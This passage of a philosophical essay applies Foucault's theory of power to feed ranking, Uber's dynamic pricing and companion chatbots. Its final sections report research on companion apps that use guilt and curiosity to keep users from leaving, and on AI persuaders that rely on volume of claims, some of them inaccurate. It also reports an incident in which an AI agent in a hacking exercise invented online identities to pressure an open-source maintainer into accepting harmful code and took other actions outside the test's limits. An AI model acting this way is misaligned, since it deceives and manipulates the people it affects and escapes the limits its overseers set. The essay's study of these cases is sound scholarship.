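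Unlike pupils at school, users of a ranked feed don't learn how they have been classed. A boy who gets a C learns how his teacher has classed him, and may start to think of himself as a C student. A user whose profile groups her with people who reply to alarming posts after ten at night will never hear about that group, so she can't appeal against belonging to it or feel ashamed of it. Much of Foucault's earlier work was about people who became subjects by taking on such categories, but she can't take on a category she doesn't know about.

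The software doesn't necessarily bypass a user when she acts, since many users notice the ranking and respond to it. The quarter of participants who were already on X's chronological tab had chosen it, since the ranked tab was the default. Others try to manipulate the ranking. Some write "unalive" for "kill" because they believe that posts about death get demoted, and someone who wants fewer videos of car crashes may deliberately swipe past them quickly. People also leave, as the Facebook and Instagram participants did for part of the day, though they left when the ranking was switched off.

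Rouvroy and Berns could answer that gaming the system only gives it more data to learn from. Once enough people write "unalive", the software can treat it like "kill". This is a good reason to doubt that such tricks set users free, but it does little to show that users aren't acting. A parent who finds a child's second phone also learns from the child's resistance, and Foucault thought power relations consisted largely of this sort of exchange.

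The X trial is stronger evidence against the idea that ranking bypasses the subject. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the ranking had a lasting effect because users decided to follow certain accounts and kept following them. The software may have predicted these decisions without using information about anyone's reasons, but users could still have had reasons, and they could have scrolled on instead of following.

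Moods are harder to classify. When hostile posts make a user angrier and she doesn't notice why, nobody has given her anything to consider. This resembles the weak dose of a drug that makes a prisoner careless without making him talk. She can still stop before she sends the furious reply, so by the test used in the drug example this influence is power, but it relies less on her participation than a threat does.

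Rouvroy and Berns's description fits some other systems better than it fits feeds. Suppose a bank's software, acting on a prediction, refuses a woman's card at a petrol station because her recent purchases resemble a thief's. Nothing she says to the cashier will make the payment go through, so the refusal is force as far as that payment is concerned. She can still pay in cash or ring the bank. Foucault's distinction between power and force can handle this case without a third category.

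### Who acts when the model finds the means

A manager at a platform company sets a target, such as more time spent in the app. Engineers choose which reactions to predict and try different weights for them until the figure rises. The model then learns to predict that one of the two sisters will stay longer after posts about burglaries and the other after videos of dogs. Nobody at the company decided to frighten the first sister, and perhaps nobody there knows they are doing it.

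Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that the most advanced AI systems have moved beyond the reach of law. Their makers may act legally or illegally, but he thinks the systems' own reasoning and decisions are neither legal nor illegal, because they no longer come from persons to whom the law can attribute an intention. He compares this with Foucault's account of governmentality, which works by arranging things so that people behave in certain ways, rather than by issuing laws as a sovereign would.

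Veitch is right that the usual idea of intention fits the burglary posts badly. But his argument is about AI in general, and some of his examples are agents that run on decentralised networks and control their own money. It is much easier to hold a company responsible for its feed, because the company can change a ranking weight at any time. Piccardi's team changed the order of posts from outside the company, with a browser extension.

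The feed also differs from the patterns that Foucault called intentional and nonsubjective. In the town where teenagers spend every spring on practice papers, nobody set out to produce that result. With the feed, somebody chose the target, and somebody else checks each week whether the company has met it. They are like an employer who tells a salesman to double his sales and doesn't ask how. At first the employer may not know that the salesman is frightening elderly customers, but if he keeps the target after complaints arrive, he has decided to keep it knowing what it leads to.

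It is hard to infer a company's intentions from what its feed shows. X's ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023, under Elon Musk, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar tilt towards right-wing content when Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, under different owners. The tilt could be a by-product of ranking posts to increase something else, such as replies. In that case Musk may not have chosen it, although he could have had it removed.

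### Which options look realistic

The trials tested what people saw and thought over a few weeks. A feed may also affect which courses of action a person thinks are open to her. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems do this when they rank paths, recommend professions or assess whether someone is suited to them. Some futures then seem desirable and achievable, while others go unnoticed.

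Ji adapts a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they face a large decision that is hard to reverse and recognize it as their own. They drift when they take one small step after another without seeing that they are committing themselves. In conversion, somebody pushes them into a new outlook before they can examine it. Ji's "illusion of opting" is drift or conversion that looks like opting because the screen shows plenty of options and nobody is being forced. In one of Ji's examples, a student picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler programming tasks that beginners used to do.

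A school-leaver's feed might be full of young men who say they live off currency trading, and contain nothing about a firm in her town that is looking for an apprentice electrician. She can still apply, but Foucault's field of possible action includes the likely results of each option, and the feed has affected what she thinks those results are. If the apprenticeship never crosses her mind, it isn't among her available courses of action in Tanabe's sense, even though she remains free to take it by Foucault's test.

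Families and towns have also always shaped people's ideas of what they could do. A girl whose uncles all worked down the mine had a narrow idea of what people do for a living. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable and thinks the danger lies in speed and apparent certainty. People usually find out what they want by trying things, being disappointed and changing their minds, and a confident plan from a system can cut this short. The harm is also likely to be unequal. A student with a lawyer and two doctors in the family can compare a recommendation with what they tell her, but for someone with fewer people to ask, it may become "the dominant map of the future".

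The argument is conceptual, and Ji supports it with cases rather than measurements. The trials on Facebook, Instagram and X don't test it, because their questions were about politics, not careers. A researcher could test it by re-ranking school-leavers' feeds for a year and asking them, before and after, which jobs they thought they could get.

Ji wants designers to keep alternatives visible until people make a commitment they can't undo. In a feed, that would conflict with ranking posts by the likes and replies they are predicted to get. A notice about an apprenticeship gets few of either, so a company that wanted the school-leaver to see it would have to place it higher than its predicted likes and replies justify.

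## Power that is hard to reverse: drivers managed by an algorithm

A driver who closes the Uber app stops earning, whereas a user who closes an app because she dislikes her feed loses very little. Uber matches passengers with drivers and sets the fare and the driver's pay. Drivers have no shifts or foreman and decide for themselves when to log in, but Uber can still affect where they wait, whom they pick up and how late they stay out.

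### An evening on the app

A driver in London logs in to the Uber app and waits for an offer. The app offers him a trip and shows what he will earn, and he can accept or decline. Uber pays him only from when he accepts until he drops the passenger off, so he isn't paid for the time he spends waiting for an offer.

Because drivers aren't paid for waiting, Uber has power over them without having to threaten them. Suppose the app offers a driver £9 for a half-hour trip, and he thinks the next offer will be £12 for a trip of the same length. If that offer comes in five minutes, declining the first earns him £12 in 35 minutes, a better rate than £9 in 30. If it takes twenty minutes, he earns £12 in 50 minutes, which is a worse rate. With these figures, he should decline only if he expects to wait less than ten minutes. When more drivers log in, everyone waits longer and the £9 trip becomes worth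 taking, although nobody has ordered him to take it and the offer hasn't changed.

Companies that run such apps also use bonuses and ratings. A bonus might pay an extra £40 for twenty trips by Sunday night, so a tired driver who has done eighteen has a reason to keep working. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement urging governments to protect gig workers, reports that some workers felt bonuses, ratings and similar pressures had pushed them into accepting unsafe jobs. A company can also deactivate a driver's account, which locks him out of the app. By Foucault's test, the prospect of deactivation is power, because the driver can respond to it by being more polite or taking more trips. Deactivation itself is force with respect to work on that app, because he can no longer accept trips.

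Uber also varies the pay. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that Uber used to base fares in Britain on distance and duration and keep a fixed share, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and drivers report that it covered the whole country by the summer. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance that either person will cancel, and other factors that Uber hasn't disclosed. When Uber took 25 per cent, a driver knew that a £40 fare meant £30 in pay. Drivers can no longer work out the fare from their pay, and Uber has removed the fare from their weekly statements.

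### The five headings applied to Uber

Foucault wanted to establish five things about any power relation, and they help explain how Uber can direct so many drivers without a foreman.

Apart from money, the main difference between Uber and its drivers is what they know. Uber knows what the passenger paid and how many other drivers are nearby, while the driver knows little beyond his own trips. Foucault says that power relations both depend on such differences and produce them. Every trip adds to the records that Uber can use to price the next one, so the driver widens the gap by working.

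Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and patterns of behaviour. The "right price" could mean the pay that suits a driver best or the lowest pay the driver will accept, and it is impossible to tell from trip records which the managers had in mind.

Uber manages drivers partly through surveillance and rules that may not be explicit. At a workshop that Binns and colleagues held with 15 drivers, one said he got no offers for a while and wondered whether this was because he had just rejected two. The researchers didn't establish that Uber has such a rule, but the driver can't be sure it doesn't, so he accepts the next trip "whether it suits me or not", much as a prisoner in the Panopticon behaves because a guard may be watching from the tower.

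Uber looks like a loose institution because it long treated its British drivers as independent contractors and needs few supervisors, since passengers do some of the supervising when they rate drivers. In *Foucault's Ethics of Power*, Wolf similarly attributes the power of prison guards to the people whose roles support theirs, such as the warden, the prison doctor and the parole board. Prisoners lack that support, though they can gain some by protesting together or by getting journalists to expose a brutal warden. A driver working alone is in much the same position until he gets support from other drivers, a union or a lawyer.

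Dynamic pricing is more refined, to use the last heading, than anything a parent or prison governor could manage. The price depends partly on the chance that the driver will cancel, so Uber accounts for this small act of resistance before the driver has decided on it. Extra drivers cost Uber very little while they wait. One driver said, "They have no cost, but we have cost."

### What 1.5 million trips show

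People in Britain and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, used this right on behalf of Uber drivers, and 258 of them volunteered their records for research. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with the organisation for two years and let drivers help decide what to measure. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, without identifying numbers for the trips, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by their times.

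Hourly pay depends on which hours count as work, and drivers and Uber disagree about that. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping the passenger off. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available. Between 2020 and 2024, average pay before fuel, insurance and repairs was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
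|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour of trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The two pay rows compare the year before with the year after, adjusted for inflation. The fall in pay is much larger when waiting time is counted. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

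Uber has said that its share remained stable, and the mean share was still 25 per cent, but Uber can keep more money at the same mean by taking a larger share of higher fares and a smaller share of lower ones. At a flat 25 per cent, it keeps £12.50 in total from a £10 fare and a £40 fare. If it keeps 10 per cent of the smaller fare and 40 per cent of the larger one, its average share per trip is still 25 per cent, but it keeps £17. The researchers found that Uber's share rose with the fare, to more than half on some trips, while on others Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

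The earlier figure in the last row of the table covers January 2020 to February 2022. Uber's commission was only 20 per cent for part of that time, so some of the 38 per cent rise may have come before dynamic pricing. The money is also not all profit, since Uber has other costs.

Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, and the researchers found no clear difference in their hours or experience.

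Drivers at the workshop also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, and then used them to predict pay in another year. They scored the predictions by R-squared, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for guessing the average and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' knowledge of the old system may no longer help them.

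The full results support this conclusion less clearly. A model trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data, so a pattern from well before dynamic pricing still predicted pay after it was introduced. The score of −54 may partly reflect a change in how Uber recorded its data in 2022. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data, which suggests that drivers could learn the new pattern in time.

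The sample is also small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, and drivers who request their data may be more dissatisfied than most. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed over the same period. The study shows convincingly that Uber now divides fares differently, but it can't show how much of the fall in pay is due to dynamic pricing.

### What drivers did about it

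The simplest way for a driver to resist is to decline a bad offer. But another driver may then take it, so declining puts pressure on Uber only if enough drivers do it. Some at the workshop expected experienced drivers to hold out for better pay while newcomers accepted whatever they were offered. In the trip data, being choosy didn't obviously help, since drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose had accepted slightly more of their offers than the others.

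Drivers could in principle act together, for example by all logging off outside an airport until the shortage raised pay. But the first driver to log back in would get the best trips, so each driver would have a reason to log back in early.

Other drivers asked passengers what they had paid. One learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Under the old 25 per cent commission, he would have earned £48. Uber has since banned drivers from asking. In his 1982 essay, Foucault describes struggle as a frontier for power, where people who had steered others' actions in advance can only react to them afterwards. The ban was a reaction of this kind, and it brought the drivers' questions back under Uber's rules.

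A driver who challenged Uber about his share of the fare recalled Uber replying, "you saw the upfront price, you took it". Uber treated his acceptance of the trip as consent to its terms, but the cost of waiting for another trip better explains why he accepted one he thought unfair.

Drivers had more success when they acted through institutions. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that they were workers, not independent contractors, and upheld the tribunal's view that waiting counts as working time. Binns and colleagues say that Uber has only partly complied, because it still doesn't pay for waiting. The data requests gave drivers a way around the ban on asking passengers, at least after the fact. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average share each week, but not its share of each trip.

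American drivers have also pooled their records. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool built for labour organisers. Its data showed an average company share of 30 per cent across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers. According to Binns and colleagues, the project influenced a Colorado law that makes companies tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it.

These efforts changed drivers' legal status and some of what they know, but didn't give them a say in the price. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain two years after it lost in the Supreme Court.

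### The wife who could resist

In the January 1984 interview, Foucault gave the traditional marriage of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as an example of domination. The wife had some power, since she could be unfaithful, get money out of her husband or refuse him sex. But Foucault dismissed these as "a certain number of tricks" that never reversed the situation.

A wife might win every argument about the housekeeping money for thirty years and still have to ask her husband for it. This kind of resistance affects what happens within a relationship but not its terms. Foucault's 1982 essay similarly describes domination as a situation "more or less taken for granted" that a long confrontation has consolidated.

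Freyenhagen places power relations on a continuum with two dimensions: how free people are to resist and act otherwise, and how far they can reverse their roles. Open games are at one end. For example, Foucault remarked in the same interview that a young interviewer may start out intimidated by an older man and end up intimidating him. The relation between a professor and a student is somewhere in the middle. The student can contest a mark or make a complaint, and student evaluations may affect the professor's promotion.

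Domination is at the other end of the continuum, which Freyenhagen's summary defines as having no freedom and no reversibility at all. Foucault's example doesn't fully meet this definition because the wife had some freedom, so her marriage belongs very close to that end but not quite at it.

A relation can also be high on one dimension and low on the other. Freyenhagen suggests that in marriages between men and women today, gender roles are often still fairly fixed, but either partner can leave much more easily than in the nineteenth century.

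Uber drivers are in a similar position. A driver can log off, sign up with a competitor or look for other work. While he stays, he can reverse very little, because he can't set a price, see how Uber calculated it or make the company pay for his waiting. The student can ask someone else to re-mark an essay, but the driver who complained about his share was told that he had accepted it. The drivers are therefore closer to being dominated than the student is. They are still less dominated than the nineteenth-century wife, because they can leave and because courts and legislatures have changed some of the terms. This comparison depends on collective action, since a driver judging only by what he can do alone would consider his position much closer to hers.

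Some drivers can also stop more easily than others. A student who drives on Saturdays for spending money can stop whenever she likes, while a man who borrowed to buy his car and supports three children can stop too but might lose the car. Companies also differ. A study of couriers for the delivery company Wolt, which Binns and colleagues cite, found that workers saw Wolt's automated management as less harsh than Uber's.

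### Accepting a relation as fixed

Freyenhagen also distinguishes states of domination from what Foucault called "effects of domination". He thinks these effects arise when people treat a power relation as more fixed than it is, which helps to make it more fixed. In a state of domination, people's beliefs hardly matter, just as a man in chains stays where he is whatever he thinks about the chains.

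One driver at the workshop said drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". If most drivers believe this, few will join a union or request their data, and Uber will have less reason to change anything. The common idea that drivers are entrepreneurs may have a similar effect, because it encourages them to improve their own strategy instead of seeking better terms for everyone. But acceptance is far from complete, since surveys of platform workers in Britain find strong support for more rights and representation.

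This distinction is useful in deciding what to do, because a court order can remove a barrier that drivers can't remove themselves, while a published analysis of their pay can persuade them that the barrier is weaker than they thought. But the distinction is less clear than the example of the chains suggests. The nineteenth-century wife was in a state of domination, but what judges, neighbours and husbands believed about marriage did much to keep her there. And a driver who thinks he can't change Uber's pricing by himself is right, though he may be mistaken about what drivers could do together.

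### Whether Foucault can call it bad

The philosophers Nancy Fraser and Jürgen Habermas argued that Foucault described power brilliantly but had no grounds for condemning any of it. In *Foucault on Modern Power: Empirical Insights and Normative Confusions* (1981), Fraser wanted a way to tell acceptable forms of power from unacceptable ones. Suppose a driver complains that Uber hides its share of the fare. Uber's lawyer could reply that parents, teachers and doctors also influence what people do, often without explaining themselves, and that Foucault called all of this power. To answer the lawyer, the driver needs a reason why Uber's power is worse.

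Habermas's version goes further. As Wolf reconstructs it, criticism requires standards that can be justified universally. But Foucault treats what counts as true in a society as dependent on its power relations, so any standard he used would also be a product of power. He would have no reason to prefer it to the standards of the people he criticises, and Habermas concluded that he was simply taking sides.

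Freyenhagen answers that Foucault did openly state a standard. In the 1984 interview, Foucault said that people should find rules and habits that allow them to play games of power "with a minimum of domination". By this standard, a relation is worse the closer it comes to domination. The driver can therefore reply to the lawyer that a parent's authority normally loosens as the child grows up, whereas hiding the fare makes it harder for drivers ever to challenge their pay.

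Freyenhagen thinks critics missed this standard because they were looking for a positive ideal backed by a theory. People can recognise an evil and try to reduce it without first describing a perfect society. He also thinks Foucault avoided telling readers what to do because a philosopher who issues instructions is claiming authority over them.

The standard allows exceptions. Freyenhagen accepts that some domination may be the lesser evil, for instance when people restrain someone to prevent a rape. If a passenger reports an assault, a company could likewise be right to lock the driver out while it investigates, even though he can do nothing about the lockout in the meantime.

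This reply answers the claim that Foucault had no standard, but it is weaker against Habermas, who asked what justified that standard. Freyenhagen rejects that demand and suggests that the wish to minimise domination is part of how modern people see the world. This gives an Uber shareholder no reason to change her mind if she thinks cheap, reliable taxis matter more than drivers' control over their work. Perhaps nobody can offer the universal proof that Habermas wanted, but that would be a problem for everyone's standards and wouldn't justify Foucault's.

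The standard also leaves out some of what is wrong with bad work. Human Rights Watch cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. That would be bad even if the couriers had voted for the pay formula. If a company doubled everyone's pay without asking them, they would be much better off but no more able to reverse the power relation. Foucault's defenders can point out that poverty makes it harder to leave, so better pay does reduce domination. But being unable to afford dinner is bad for a courier whether or not she wants to leave.

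### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates companies that organise work through apps and websites. It covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't help the British drivers in the Oxford study. Its rules on personal data and automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees:

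- Companies must tell workers which automated systems they use, the main factors in the systems' decisions and how much each factor counts, including how a worker's own behaviour affects them. They must do so by the first working day, and again before any change that affects working conditions.
- They may not use these systems to process workers' private conversations, collect data about them while they are off duty, or predict whether they will organise or bargain collectively.
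- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the company must give its reasons in writing.
- Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that a system made or supported, and the company must name a contact person with the authority to discuss it.
- Companies must review the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part, and employ enough trained people who can override the systems.

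The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024), adds that companies may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their health. This ban could cover a bonus that keeps exhausted drivers on the road, although courts will have to decide what counts as "undue" pressure.

The directive also creates a presumption that a person is an employee if the facts show that a company directs and controls their work. The company then has to prove otherwise. National law determines which facts count. For people already working under a contract on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

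The duty to explain how a driver's behaviour affects decisions could be the most useful of these rules. A driver who suspects he was denied a trip because he rejected two others would learn the actual rule, which he could then work around or dispute. The limits on data make it safer for drivers to organise, which is how they have won most of their concessions. The rules on automated management do much less to make a company's power reversible. A company must explain how it prices a trip and, as Human Rights Watch notes, consult workers' representatives before it substantially changes the system, but it can still set the price over their objections.

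EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most were late. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), an article on the Polish draft law dated 27 October, said that no country had fully done so. A month later, Human Rights Watch found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had. Eight others, including Germany, hadn't published a draft, and France's labour minister had admitted that France would miss the deadline. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

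Workers in a country that missed the deadline may still have some protection. Spain introduced its own presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium did so in 2023, according to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a law firm's survey of national plans. The Commission can also take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the platform directive, and Human Rights Watch thinks some governments may be holding back in the hope that it will.

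## Whether an AI can exercise power: companion chatbots and agents

A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend or partner. When a user says goodnight, the chatbot may answer "You're leaving already?" She can close the app whenever she likes and, unlike an Uber driver who logs off, loses no money by leaving. Yet such replies keep people talking, which raises the question of who, if anyone, is exercising power over them.

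### Saying goodbye to a companion app

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the 1,200 replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative, from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Some suggested the user was leaving too soon, some that the companion would suffer, and some that the user would miss out on something. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced no manipulative replies.

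Real users often close an app without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations the researchers examined, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent included a goodbye, but more than half of the longest ones did. So the people most likely to get such a reply are those who have been talking for a long time.

To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and his colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. The researchers had written Jessie's answer in advance, and a button for ending the conversation appeared right after it. The table shows what people did next, on average. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how ready they would be to stop using the app.

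| How the chatbot answered the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Readiness to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user had not answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
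| Plea that it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint worked best and did not make people more inclined to quit, so a company that only counted complaints would have no reason to drop it. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages. Guilt and enjoyment did not, although the pleas seem designed to make people feel guilty. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters said again that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm suggested talking again after eight that evening.

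The participants were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who needed to leave. They had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show how a plea affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

The replies are power by Foucault's test, because the user can close the app throughout. They fit the verbs "induces" and "seduces" in his list of what power does. They change how leaving looks to her. After the plea, she may feel that she is walking out on somebody rather than ending a chat. The reply that mentions a grabbed arm describes force, but it can't physically hold her. If a company disabled the button for closing the app, it would be using force to block that one way of leaving, though she could still switch off her phone.

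### When persuasion is more than information

Foucault separated communication from power, but also wrote that communication has effects of power because it changes what each side knows. Jessie's hint is an easy case, since it told people almost nothing and kept them in the chat by withholding information.

Persuasion is harder to classify because it often works by giving people facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to, and compared each shift in agreement with the shift after a chat unrelated to politics.

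The AI systems moved people about 13 points. Ordinary online workers moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them then spent another eight hours studying the AI, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

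The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Normally it sent 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a partner was telling them falsehoods.

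In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. This experiment is closer to Foucault's subject than the others because it measured what people did, not just what they thought.

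When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation doesn't give anyone a lasting hold over a person, though the experiments didn't test the effect of talking to the same system every day.

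A bus timetable changes what people do, but it isn't an attempt to steer them. One way to tell steering from informing is to ask whether the speaker chose what to say because of what it would get the listener to do. In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to present facts about what individual gifts achieve. Someone who only wanted to inform a participant might also have mentioned other charities, or that she could keep the pound. The AI's information affected how she saw the likely results of giving, which are part of her field of possible action.

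This line puts a doctor who recommends a vaccine on the same side as a political campaign, because both choose their facts with a result in mind. Foucault would accept that, since for him an exercise of power need not be bad. The more serious objection is that persuading someone with facts seems to respect her judgment in a way that Jessie's hint doesn't. That defence depends on the listener being able to judge the facts, and in these experiments accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A listener who gets dozens of claims in about a quarter of an hour also has little chance to check most of them. She remains free to disagree or keep her money, but she can't easily tell whether she has a good reason to.

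### Pastoral power

Foucault called a kind of guidance that Christian churches developed "pastoral power". The pastor's aim is each person's salvation in the next world. He must be ready to sacrifice himself for his flock, and he looks after every member individually throughout life. To do this, he must know what is in people's minds, including their innermost secrets. The churches lost much of their influence from the eighteenth century on, but Foucault thought that this way of guiding people spread to doctors, psychiatrists, families, teachers and employers. Salvation came to mean health, well-being and security in this world.

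Some people now take such matters to a chatbot. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) cites research in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion and one in eight adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental health advice. Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, cites a study that ranked companionship, therapy and guidance on daily life as the top three uses of generative AI. Others ask about religion. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) tested 14 models on 120 situations where someone wants Christian guidance. With structured instructions, the models scored 10.8 points higher at recognising that a person needed a pastor, a doctor, a lawyer or the emergency services. The advice a person gets therefore depends partly on instructions that somebody else wrote and that she may never see.

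Chatbots fit the aim of pastoral power fairly well, at least in its worldly form, but they fit less well on sacrifice. Foucault contrasts the pastor with the king, who demands that his subjects make sacrifices to save the throne. Jessie's plea was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It begins with a pastor's devotion but then, like the king, demands a sacrifice, because it asks the user to give up her evening for the companion's sake. The company's profit motive doesn't by itself rule out pastoral power, since Foucault included medical services sold on the market, but a doctor who begged patients not to get better would be failing at the job.

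A companion chatbot can attend to one person at a time, as a pastor does, and at any hour, but the company decides whether it will do so throughout that person's life. A pastor can also leave, by moving to another parish, but his personality doesn't usually change suddenly, as a chatbot's can when the company alters it. When Replika removed erotic role play from its app, some users reported something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues.

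The most important test is whether a chatbot's influence depends on knowing the person's inner life. Sometimes the chatbot does draw on what a person reveals. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examined 28 answers to people considering changing their religion. In 23, the model appealed to commitment or consistency, for instance by presenting the new faith as a continuation of the person's existing values or by suggesting a small step such as attending a service. The sample is small and the researchers rated the pressure as light to moderate, but such appeals are recognisably a way of guiding someone's conduct through her conscience.

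The strongest measured effects required much less knowledge of the person. Jessie's hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The AI systems in Hackenburg's experiments out-argued debaters in conversations with strangers, mainly by making more claims. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that studies of personalised messages conflict. One found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. The evidence so far suggests that a chatbot can influence people without knowing them very well, whereas Foucault's pastor relies on knowing each person closely.

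But short experiments could easily miss what a pastor does over many years. Foucault thought that pastoral power produces a truth about the individual, which ties that person to an identity. Unlike a ranking system, which may class a user without telling her, a companion can tell her directly what kind of person she is. If it said every few weeks that she was someone who pushed people away, she might come to see herself that way and stop ringing her friends. Pastoral power fits this possibility better than it fits a clever reply to a goodbye.

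### The maintainer who said no

Companion chatbots mostly talk to people who have chosen to talk to them. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and often have access to the internet, can approach people who have never heard of them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, described such a case in its *Incident Report* in August 2026. According to the report, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was assigned a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

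AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, all but two of them by Mythos 5. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible within the rules. In others, the agent went outside the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

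The agent needed something only the maintainer could give, much as guards need a prisoner to say a name. The maintainer could refuse, so the agent was trying to act on the maintainer's conduct. The attempt can count as power on Foucault's definition even though it failed, as with the broken curfew. Refusing a change that several people seem to want is more awkward than refusing one person, even though those people don't exist, just as the gun in the earlier example wasn't loaded.

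Breaking into a computer, by contrast, is an exercise of capacity, the ability to use or change things, because a computer with a weak point can't decide to resist. If an agent got into a project's systems and inserted the code itself, it would also be using force with respect to the maintainer's decision, because the maintainer would have nothing left to approve or refuse. Engineers can repair a weak point in a system, but the defence against pressure is a person who keeps checking, and that person may be an unpaid volunteer with many other requests to read. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

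### Three answers to who exercises the power

Verbs such as "press" and "invent" make it sound as if the agent exercised power over the maintainer. Foucault wrote about relations between individuals or groups, and said that when we speak of power, we suppose that certain persons exercise it over others. Read strictly, this excludes software, but he wasn't discussing software, so his wording alone doesn't settle whether an agent can exercise power.

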